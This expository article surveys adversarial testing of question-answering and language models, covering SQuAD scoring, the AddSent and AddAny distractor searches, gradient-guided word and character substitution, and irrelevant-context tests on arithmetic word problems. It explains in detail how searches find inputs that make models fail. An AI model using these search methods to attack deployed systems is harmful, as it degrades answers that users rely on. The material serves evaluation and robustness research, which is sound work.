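# How searched input changes expose failures in reading comprehension models

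## Reading comprehension tests and the search for failures

In a reading comprehension test, a computer program answers questions about a given passage. The programs are neural networks, which researchers train on many thousands of questions with known answers and then score on similar questions held back from training. By 2017 the best model on the main test of this kind scored about seven points below human readers, and some researchers doubted that it had learned to read in any strong sense.

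Researchers can test that doubt by taking a question that the model answers correctly and altering the passage or the question. The model should keep its answer if the right answer stays the same, and change it if the question now asks something else. An adversarial search automates this by using a program to try many altered inputs and look for one on which the model behaves wrongly.

### The tasks and their scores

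Much of this work uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the paragraph, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Every answer is a continuous stretch of the passage, called a span, so a model only has to pick where it starts and ends.

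A model trained on the original SQuAD never has to decide whether the passage answers the question, because it always does. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these questions so that something in the passage looks like an answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A careless reader asked for the treaty's name would give the Bald Eagle Protection Act, but the correct response is to abstain.

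Researchers often run the same searches on two neighbouring tasks. One is natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the Stanford corpus for this task, SNLI, which has 570,152 such pairs. The instructions to crowdworkers give the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick. Models are scored by the percentage of pairs they label correctly.

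In visual question answering, or VQA, a model answers questions about a picture instead of a passage, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) collected ten human answers to every question and gave a model full marks for any answer that at least three of the ten people had given. An answer that fewer people gave earns a third of the marks for each person, so "off-white" scores 2/3 if two people wrote it.

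SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is 1 if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats each answer as a bag of words, without order, and combines two fractions: precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer, and recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. The formula is

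F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In one SQuAD passage, Nikola Tesla used an investor's money "to fund his Colorado Springs experiments". The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and the reference answer is "Colorado Springs experiments". If a model answers "Colorado Springs", both of its words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer has two of the three reference words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and a model's score is the average over all questions. On SQuAD 2.0, abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1 and any other response scores 0.

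Partial credit makes sense for SQuAD because people disagree about which words belong in an answer. The human answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues collected for SQuAD reached 86.8% F1 on the test set but only 77.0% exact match, mostly because of differences such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". But F1 measures word overlap rather than meaning, so "guilty" scores 2/3 against "not guilty".

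### What an average hides

A larger weakness is that scores are averaged over the whole test set. One crude way to answer a question is to find the sentence that shares the most words with it, then return a phrase of the type the question asks for, such as a date for "when" or a person for "who". This rule often works because people who write questions about a paragraph tend to reuse its words. The simple statistical model that accompanied SQuAD, which relied on features such as matching words and grammatical paths, found the sentence with the answer 79.3% of the time. When the crude rule and real reading lead to the same answer, a correct answer doesn't show which one a model used. If that holds for most of the test set, a model that relies on the rule will still have a good average. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

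Results on SQuAD 2.0 suggest how much the guarantee of an answer had helped models. The best model architecture that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried reached 85.8% F1 on the original dataset, but only 66.3% when trained and tested on the new version, where people scored 89.5%. A program that abstained from every question would have scored 48.9%. The model was trained on tens of thousands of unanswerable questions, so unfamiliarity with the new format cannot explain the gap.

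SQuAD 2.0 is still a fixed test, though, with the same questions for every model. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had proposed to choose the test questions with an eye to making the model fail. They first write the ordinary accuracy of a model f on a test set D as

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v((p, q, a), f),

where the sum runs over all examples, each with a passage p, a question q and an answer a, and v is the F1 of the model's answer. They then define an adversary A as any function that takes an example, and possibly the model as well, and returns an altered example (p′, q′, a′). The adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered examples:

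Adv(f) = (1/|D|) Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f).

This number is meaningful only if the altered example meets two conditions. It must be valid, which means that a person would judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′. Otherwise, an adversary could succeed by making the answer key wrong. It must also be close to the original, or the adversary could substitute a harder question on another subject. Jia and Liang define this second condition loosely, asking only that the altered example be "somehow" close. In image recognition, "close" can mean a change too small for the eye to notice, but in text one changed word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Their adversary adds a distracting sentence to the passage, which cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%.

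Adversarial accuracy depends on both the model and the adversary. A better search may lower it, so a high score shows only that this particular adversary found few failures.

### The parts of a search

An adversary of this kind needs a perturbation space, an objective, an algorithm, some degree of access to the model, and a check on validity. Software follows roughly the same division. *TextAttack* (2020) describes a widely applicable library that builds each search from a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method.

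The perturbation space is the set of altered inputs that the search may consider, such as every version of a question with some words replaced by near-synonyms. It grows very fast as the text gets longer. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the number of altered versions as (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text with W words and T substitutes for each word. The question about Astor's money has seven words, so five substitutes for each word give 279,935 altered questions. For a hundred-word passage with the same number of substitutes per word, the total has 78 digits.

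The objective is the number that the search tries to increase. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which the search can compute only if it has access to the model's probabilities. Some searches have access only to the model's answers, which provide little guidance because an answer usually stays the same through many changes before it flips. Probabilities are more useful because the probability of the correct answer can fall a little with each change, long before the answer flips. A search with full access to the model's parameters can also compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change anywhere in the input.

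A validity check throws out altered inputs that break the test's assumption. A person may do the check, or a program may do it by comparing word meanings or parts of speech.

The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with the same algorithms in three perturbation spaces, which differed in the source of the substitute words and in the filters. One algorithm, with identical settings, succeeded on 42.7% of the reviews in the first space, 67.3% in the second and 95.6% in the third. Within the first space, success rates ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2% across algorithms. A reported success rate therefore depends heavily on which changes the researchers accepted as fair, so rates from different spaces are poor evidence of which model is weaker.

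The algorithm in that comparison was beam search, which many searches on reading comprehension models also use. It starts from the original input, makes every permitted single change, and scores each result by the objective. It keeps the best b results, where b is the beam width, then makes every permitted change to each of those and again keeps the best b overall. It repeats this until one succeeds or the budget runs out. With b = 1 this is greedy search, which always takes the best next step. A wider beam helps when two changes work only in combination. Greedy search drops the first change because it achieves little alone, while beam search may keep it long enough to try the second.

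A larger search often gains little for the extra queries it needs. In the first of the three spaces, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the Yelp reviews with an average of 810 queries to the model, while beam search with a width of 8 succeeded on 42.7% with 5,546. Another method ranks the words once by how much deleting each one changes the score, then changes them in that order. It succeeded on 33.7% with 189 queries.

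### Estimating the effect of a change

Gradients make it possible to rank thousands of changes without running the model on each. A network handles every word as a list of numbers, its embedding. Hold the rest of the input fixed and write f(e) for the output, say the probability of the model's present answer, as a function of the embedding e of one word. The gradient ∇f(e) lists how fast the output changes with each number in e. If e′ is the embedding of a different word, Taylor's formula gives

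f(e′) = f(e) + (e′ − e) · ∇f(e) + terms of second and higher order,

where the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Dropping the higher terms leaves the first-order estimate:

change in output ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇f(e).

For deletion, put the zero vector in place of the word, so that e′ = 0 and the estimated change is −e · ∇f(e).

Suppose embeddings have only two entries, and a word has embedding e = (1, 2) and gradient (0.1, −0.02). Deleting the word changes the output by about −(1 × 0.1 + 2 × (−0.02)) = −0.06. Replacing it with a word whose embedding is (3, 1) changes the embedding by (2, −1), so the estimated change in output is 2 × 0.1 + (−1) × (−0.02) = 0.22. A search for deletions that preserve the model's confidence would delete the original word before one whose deletion lowers the output by 0.3.

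Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) use the estimate this way in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They define a word's importance as the model's confidence with the word minus its confidence without it, which is 0.06 in the example. Measuring this directly takes one run of the model for every word in the sentence. Estimating it for all the words takes one forward pass and one backward pass to compute the gradients.

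The saving is even greater for replacements. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for changing single characters in news articles. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place of that character and 0 everywhere else, and estimates the effect of turning character a into character b as the gradient at b minus the gradient at a. This is the same estimate written differently, because the gradient at each place of the one-hot vector is the embedding of that character times ∇f(e). A beam search of width w with r changes needs on the order of w × r passes in each direction. Trying every change by brute force multiplies that by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For a beam of 10, five changes, 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, the beam search needs on the order of 50 passes and brute force 350,000.

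The estimate is only approximate because the network is not linear. Swapping one word for another is also a large step, so the slope at the old word may be a poor guide to the output at the new one. Replacing a word with a zero vector also differs from deleting it, because the vector still occupies a place in the sentence. Even so, Feng and colleagues report that the estimate selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive check. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, use it only to shortlist replacements for each position, then run the model on those candidates to measure their real effect. More recently, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the formula to a language model's written reasoning to find the replacements that would most harm a second model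 trained on a copy of that text.

### Two opposite failures

Suppose a model correctly answers the earlier question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". If it gives a different answer to "What did Tesla use Astor's money for?", it is oversensitive, because its prediction changed although the meaning did not. If it still answers "Colorado Springs experiments" when asked "What did Edison spend Astor's money on?", it is undersensitive, because the passage mentions no such thing and the prediction should have changed. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, call the two problems complementary and note that earlier adversarial work had typically studied oversensitivity.

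The two tests need opposite validity checks. A test for oversensitivity is valid only if the rewording preserves the meaning. If the reworded question means something else, a changed answer is correct behaviour, not a failure. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", which should change a classifier's verdict. In a test for undersensitivity, the meaning has to change enough to make the old answer wrong. If "squander" replaces "spend", for example, the old answer may still be correct.

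Closeness in embedding space alone cannot show automatically whether a word swap keeps or changes the meaning of a text, because words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings whether or not they mean the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted swaps that keep the meaning, so they required the two words to be close in embedding space and to have the same part of speech. Jia and Liang used similar criteria to change the meaning of a question. They replaced its names and numbers with the nearest word in embedding space that had the same part of speech, which turned "ABC" into "NBC". Stricter constraints also reduce the number of failures a search can find. With their full set of constraints, Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

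The remaining option is to use human judges, and the results depend heavily on what they are asked to judge. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people asked whether two sentences are similar may agree merely because most of the words are the same. It proposes having them rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agree that the meaning is preserved. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) has people label both the original and the altered texts and compares their accuracy. For undersensitivity, the judges must instead confirm that the old answer no longer holds. Even careful writers sometimes fail to write questions that meet this condition. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 supposedly unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and found that seven had an answer in the passage.

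An added sentence is harder to classify as a test of oversensitivity or overstability. The model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same, which looks like oversensitivity, and the validity check is to confirm that the correct answer is unchanged. But Jia and Liang diagnose the opposite fault, overstability, because they think the model cannot distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words.

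## Adding a distracting sentence to the passage

According to a SQuAD passage about Super Bowl 50, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. In 2017 an ensemble of BiDAF models, which combines the predictions of several trained copies, correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added this sentence to the end of the passage: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean", although the new sentence is about another player in another game.

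All of Jia and Liang's searches turn an example (p, q, a) into (p + s, q, a), where s is the added text, or distractor. The original passage stays whole, so the altered example is valid as long as s does not contradict the correct answer. That is easier to ensure than a faithful rewording of the passage. Jia and Liang admit that putting s at the end of the passage is somewhat arbitrary. They avoided the middle because a new sentence there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

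### How AddSent builds a sentence

Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, produces a sentence that looks like the question but does not answer it. They illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The program first alters the question so that it is about something else. It swaps "ABC" for its neighbour "NBC" and replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". The result is "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A statement that answers this new question should be irrelevant to the original. If the program finds no word to change, it leaves the passage unchanged.

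Next, the program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and abbreviations, and chose a fake answer for each by hand. The fake answer for people is "Jeff Dean", which is why the quarterback above has that name. The real answer to the television question is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as any particular kind of name. The fake answer for that type is "Central Park".

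The program then uses about 50 hand-written rules to combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule turns "What [noun phrase] [verb phrase]?" into "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]." Here the rule produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

That sentence is grammatical, but many others are not, so the last step uses crowdworkers. Five people edit each sentence independently, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent runs the model once with each remaining sentence and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. If no sentences remain, it returns the original passage, so an AddSent score can include questions with no distractor.

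A variant, AddOneSent, skips the comparison and adds one of the approved sentences at random. It needs no access to the model, and every model gets the same passages.

The crowdworkers' filter seems to have worked well. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could count as an answer to the question. In that case, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which hardly changes the meaning. They also found seven small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

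### AddAny: a search over ten words

AddAny drops the requirement of grammar and looks for any ten words that lower the model's score. It needs the model's probability for every possible answer, because it minimises the expected F1:

E[F1] = Σ P(â) × F1(â, a),

where the sum runs over every answer â that the model could give, P(â) is the model's probability for that answer, and a is the correct answer.

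Suppose the correct answer is "Prague", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and "Chicago" a probability of 0.1. The expected F1 is 0.9. If a new word in the distractor shifts the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the model still answers "Prague" and its ordinary F1 stays at 1. But the expected F1 falls to 0.7, so the search keeps the word and continues from there.

The algorithm runs as follows:

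1. Fill the ten positions with random words from a list of the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of English text.
2. Go through the positions in random order. For each position, draw 20 random words from the same list and add all the words of the question. These are the candidates.
3. Run the model with each candidate in that position and the other nine words unchanged. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest expected F1.
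4. Stop as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. Otherwise go through all the positions again, up to six times in total.
5. If three passes have not succeeded, start four more random sequences and search all of them in parallel.

This is a coordinate-wise local search, meaning it changes one position at a time. Like greedy search, it can miss changes that work only in combination. The extra starting points in step 5 reduce that risk but require many more runs of the model. The television question has seven words, so each position has up to 27 candidates, and one pass over the ten positions takes up to 270 runs. Three passes with one sequence and three more with five sequences take up to 4,860 runs for a single question.

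The result is gibberish that reuses many words from the question. The algorithm doesn't prevent this text from contradicting the correct answer, but Jia and Liang found no contradictions in the 100 failures they checked. AddCommon runs the same search but removes the question's words from the candidates, so it can add only common words.

### The scores of 2017

Jia and Liang tried all four methods on 1,000 SQuAD questions. Their targets were BiDAF and another model, Match-LSTM, each as a single model and as an ensemble. The average F1 of these four systems was 75.7 on the original passages and fell under every method:

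| Method | Added text | Access to the model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, chosen at random | None | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst of up to five approved sentences | Its answer to each version | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Its answer probabilities, in up to thousands of runs | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten words, either common or from the question | Its answer probabilities, in up to thousands of runs | 6.7 |

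None of the methods needs gradients. AddAny and AddCommon run the same search, except that only AddAny can draw on the question's own words, so the gap between their results shows how much those words contribute. AddOneSent also shows the effect of resembling the question. Its single added sentence, which resembles the question and is chosen without running the model, lowered scores slightly more than AddCommon's long search over common words.

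Still, AddCommon lowered the models' scores by almost 30 points without deliberately using any words from the question. A model that only looked for the sentence most similar to the question should have ignored most of those sequences, so word matching is probably not the only weakness these searches found.

AddSent cut the average score of sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4, including twelve that Jia and Liang had not used while developing the method. The two best scores under AddSent, 46.2 and 46.6, came from versions of a model called Mnemonic Reader. Jia and Liang suggest that one of its layers, which relates distant parts of the passage to each other, helped it find all the evidence for the correct answer. Doing well on the original passages helped little against AddSent. The model with the highest original score fell from 81.1 to 39.4, while another fell only from 77.0 to 40.3.

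These figures are now history. All sixteen models are older than BERT, and far better ones have replaced them.

### Human readers on the same passages

The models' low scores would mean little if people made the same mistakes, so Jia and Liang gave each passage and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent.

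Much of the 13.1-point drop in human accuracy under AddSent comes from how it selects examples. It keeps the worst result from up to five versions of a passage, and people make occasional slips on any text. Suppose that a group of readers gets 5% of questions wrong through inattention alone. If five such groups answered each question independently and only the worst answer counted, the measured error rate would rise to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if nobody had added a sentence.

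A trained model of this kind gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the worst of five versions counts against it only if the added sentences change its answer. AddOneSent gives people one attempt at each question, so it allows a fair comparison between people and models. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8.

### Where the wrong answers came from

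Jia and Liang isolated the effect of the added sentence by looking at questions that a model had answered exactly right before the change. When one of the four main models got such a question wrong under AddSent, its new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the figure was 27.3%, so most human errors were ordinary mistakes.

In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF model gave an answer longer than 29 words, the length of the longest reference answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so the predicted end can move into the added sentence while the start stays where it was. The model then returns everything in between.

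A single substitution was often enough to produce a misleading sentence. Among 100 failures of the BiDAF ensemble, 75 involved a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date, with some sentences in more than one group. In one case, the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?" and the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption". The model took its answer, "corruption", from the added sentence even though that sentence was about the wrong country, which fits Jia and Liang's diagnosis of overstability.

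The BiDAF ensemble was more likely to still answer correctly when the question shared a sequence of four words with the original passage. Such questions made up 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures. It also did better on short questions, as those of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of its successes but only 11.8% of its failures. Jia and Liang attribute the effect of length to how AddSent works. If AddSent changes one word in a long question, the added sentence still shares most of its words with the question, but changing one word in a short question may remove most of the resemblance.

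We would expect both patterns from a model that picks the sentence most similar to the question. When the original passage repeats four words of the question in order, it already contains a strong match. When the question is short, the added sentence is a weak match. The model may therefore answer some questions correctly through the same word matching that causes its failures, because the correct sentence is the better match. These are only correlations, though, and shared wording also makes a question easier for a model that reads properly.

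### Why some distractors work on other models

Jia and Liang also tested whether a passage altered to make one of the four systems fail would make the other three fail. AddSent passages worked nearly as well on the other systems, with an average F1 of 31.3 for the targeted system and 36.1 for the others. AddAny passages were much less effective on systems they had not targeted, where the average F1 was 51.0, compared with 6.7 for the targeted system.

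The likely reason is how much choice each search has. AddSent picks from at most five sentences, which are the same for every model, and all of them resemble the question in a way that misleads all four systems. Its choice still matters a little, because passages selected against one system were harder for the others than AddOneSent's random choices, which left an average F1 of 43.4. Some sentences must therefore be more misleading than others to models in general.

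AddAny searches an enormous number of word sequences, using one model's probabilities to guide every step. It can find ten words that exploit peculiarities of that model's parameters, which a model with different parameters may not share. Closely related models share more of these peculiarities. Sequences that AddAny found against the BiDAF ensemble cut the single BiDAF model's score to 25.0, the lowest for any system that was not the target. Even 51.0 is well below the original 75.7, so part of the effect carried over.

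### Later models on the same tests

Fine-tuned models improved quickly after 2017. Miller, Krauth and colleagues ran AddSent and AddOneSent on 93 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). XLNet, one of the strongest, scored 95.1 F1 on ordinary SQuAD and 83.5 on AddOneSent. A baseline version of BERT-Large scored 92.7 and 71.1. Both models did far better on AddOneSent than the sixteen models of 2017, which had averaged 46.6, but XLNet's score still fell further than people's had.

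On average, a model that scored one point higher on SQuAD scored about one and a half points higher on AddOneSent. But the SQuAD score did not reliably predict a particular model's AddOneSent score. A variant of the Reinforced Mnemonic Reader scored 88.1 on SQuAD and 71.4 on AddOneSent, while a variant of BiDAF scored 87.4 and only 54.8. Miller and colleagues found much tighter relationships when they used new passages from newspapers, Reddit or product reviews instead of adding a distractor, so a distractor test measures something that ordinary accuracy partly misses.

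Average scores on these tests can also understate how much distracting sentences reduce accuracy. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports that ELECTRA-small, a small fine-tuned model, reached 62.7% exact match on the whole AddOneSent test set. The study classed 728 of the 1,787 examples as distracting, and the model got only 45.3% of those right, compared with 74.7% of the rest.

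General-purpose language models did not solve the problem at first. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on AddSentDiverse, a variant of AddSent. With three solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 fell from 89.64 to 68.04 F1 and gpt-3.5-turbo fell from 80.65 to 57.99. Without the examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored only 55.26 even on the original passages. Ye and colleagues attribute this low score largely to its full-sentence replies, which lower F1 even when they contain the right answer. The drop is therefore more informative than the score itself.

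There is no good measurement of how the large language models of 2025 and 2026 do on AddSent. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) plotted the AddSent scores of three sizes of Llama 3 against their scores on ordinary SQuAD, but those models are now more than two years old. The AddSent scores from 2026 are for small fine-tuned models. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports scores for two of them before any training on AddSent sentences. ELECTRA-small, with 14 million parameters, scored 53.99% exact match on AddSent and 78.16% on ordinary SQuAD. ELECTRA-base, with 110 million, scored 68.90% and 85.46%.

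Even these figures should be read with caution. In one breakdown of ELECTRA-small's results, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh count 1,471 correct answers out of 3,560, which is 41%, not 54%. They also name confusion over negation as the largest source of error, although none of AddSent's automatic steps is designed to add a "not".

Running AddSent on a current model would be easy, because it needs only the model's answers, but the result would be hard to interpret. Jia and Liang published their data in 2017, so a current model may have been trained on the altered passages. AddAny would avoid this problem by searching for new word sequences, but it needs probabilities for whole answers, and a chat model generates its answer piece by piece.

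### Evidence from similar tests

The closest evidence on newer models comes from tests that change or add text in other ways. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD passages with versions from Wikipedia's edit history and collected 234 questions on which such edits had misled older models. GPT-4o's reply contained a correct answer for 93.16% of these questions with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones. Some of that drop may be due to problems with the edited passages, since human checkers judged only 86% valid in a sample of 210 that had misled older models.

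Their edits also differ from AddSent, which never changes the sentence containing the answer. Their edits left that sentence unchanged in only 34.5% of the cases that misled a model, compared with 71.5% of the cases that did not. GPT-4o's errors are therefore weak evidence about how it would handle a distractor.

Other studies use longer distractors. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) uses questions that require facts from several documents, and adds evidence for a wrong answer that only minor details rule out. A range of models, including GPT-4, performed worse as a result. Distractors also occur in retrieval, where a program searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the model's prompt, because some results look relevant but don't contain the answer. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) measured how strongly such passages affect models from the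 Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. It found broadly consistent effects, and suggests that larger models generally handle irrelevant passages better.

*Sieve and Sage* (2026) reports that, in a retrieval setting, adversarial documents lowered a language model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical questions, from 35.09% to 24.56%. These percentages match 20 and 14 correct answers out of 57, so the drop may reflect as few as six questions. In another condition, conflicting documents lowered accuracy to 22.81%. That result is weaker evidence of distraction, because a document that contradicts the correct answer would fail Jia and Liang's validity check.

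A distractor's resemblance to the question still seems to affect reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted distractors by how similar their embeddings were to the question's. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra steps were not simply a response to more text. The paper's explanation is that the models treat similar distractors as useful information, much as Jia and Liang argued about the models of 2017.

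Simply adding a lot of irrelevant text may do less harm. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a four-step deduction fixed and surrounded it with irrelevant rules. Most of the models tested, all with publicly available parameters, remained stable with 32 such rules, and several, including Gemma 3 27B, still solved every problem with 128. But a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% accuracy with 64, and the larger or reasoning-trained models were not consistently better than the rest. These were artificial logic problems rather than prose passages, so the contrast with *Lost in the Noise* is only suggestive.

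## Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic word problems

In an arithmetic word problem, a number from an irrelevant sentence can enter the calculation at any of several steps, whereas a distractor in a SQuAD passage mainly gives the model a wrong phrase to copy. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lucy, who has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves 65 + 15 − 4 = $76. When the problem also included the sentence "Lucy's mother's monthly rent is $10", an OpenAI model of the time calculated 65 + 15 − 4 − 10 = $66.

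The model's arithmetic is correct, but it subtracted a number that has nothing to do with Lucy's account. It made the same mistake whether the prompt led it to reason step by step, split the problem into smaller questions, or write a short program.

A distractor can also cause an error when the model doesn't use its number. In another of their problems, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After a sentence was added about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. It didn't use the ten, but it no longer accounted for how long a bar lasts. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that irrelevant text in synthetic problems with controlled distractors changed which steps models took and made their arithmetic less accurate.

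### Sentences made from templates

Shi and colleagues built a test, GSM-IC, from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school-level problems. They picked 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and prepared eight sentence templates for each. Four were closely related to the problem's topic and four were unrelated, such as "The shoe size of [person] is [number]." The person could be a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, or a stranger. The number could be similar in size to those in the problem or very different. Filling in the blanks gave 58,052 altered problems.

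They checked by hand that the new sentences were acceptable English and left the answer unchanged. In one problem, Kim grows cherry saplings and the solver must find how many "she" has left. An added sentence about potatoes that Kim's mother plants would make "she" ambiguous, so they replaced the pronoun with Kim's name.

GSM-IC tests every model on the same fixed list of problems and irrelevant sentences, whereas AddSent searches for the sentence that leads a particular model to its worst answer. Average accuracy on GSM-IC therefore reflects typical distractors, and a search against the model might find ones that lower accuracy much more.

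On a sample of 4,000 altered problems, step-by-step prompting solved 72.4%, compared with 95.0% of the 100 originals. Some of that drop may not be due to distraction. Shi and colleagues chose problems that their methods had already solved, and a few of those successes may have been so lucky that any change in wording would have undone them.

They also used a stricter measure, which counts an original problem as solved only if the model gets every sampled version of it right. By this measure, step-by-step prompting solved 6% of the original problems. This is closer to a worst-case test, since a model fails a problem if it gets any one of about 40 versions wrong, but it covers only the sentences on the list. As with AddSent's worst-of-five scores, occasional random mistakes also lower the result substantially. A solver that made them on 1% of versions would fail about a third of the original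 problems.

As with AddSent, the distractors lowered accuracy more when they resembled the original text. Accuracy was 63.1% with sentences on the topic of the problem and 80.7% with sentences on another topic. It was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the number mattered less: accuracy was 70.2% with similar numbers and 74.6% with very different ones.

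### Statements that seem to matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote distractors that are harder to recognize as irrelevant. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers can be changed, then added statements that seem relevant but require no calculation. They call this set NoOp, for "no operation".

In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." Size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

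All the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on NoOp, including OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview:

| Model | Accuracy without the added statements | Accuracy on NoOp |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These results are also averages over templates, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not search for statements that would make a particular model fail. They think that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. For example, they observed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. GPT-4o and o1-mini had almost the same accuracy as o1-preview without the added statements but lost about twice as much with them, so a model's accuracy without the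 statements was a poor guide to how much they would reduce it.

### Three kinds of distractor in Bengali

A more recent test comes from Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*. They started from two existing sets of Bengali word problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and had a language model write three kinds of distractor:

- A related-entity distractor gives a quantity of the same thing that belongs to someone else, such as the number of lollipops that a girl's sister has.
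- An orthogonal-attribute distractor gives a different property of something in the problem, such as how long a walk takes when the question asks how far it is.
- A null-effect distractor describes an event that changes nothing, such as a farmer who considers raising his egg prices but decides against it.

After GPT-4.1 and one human reviewer checked that the answers had not changed, 3,685 altered problems remained, with an average of 2.7 distractors each. Every model received the same distractors, so this test did not involve a search either.

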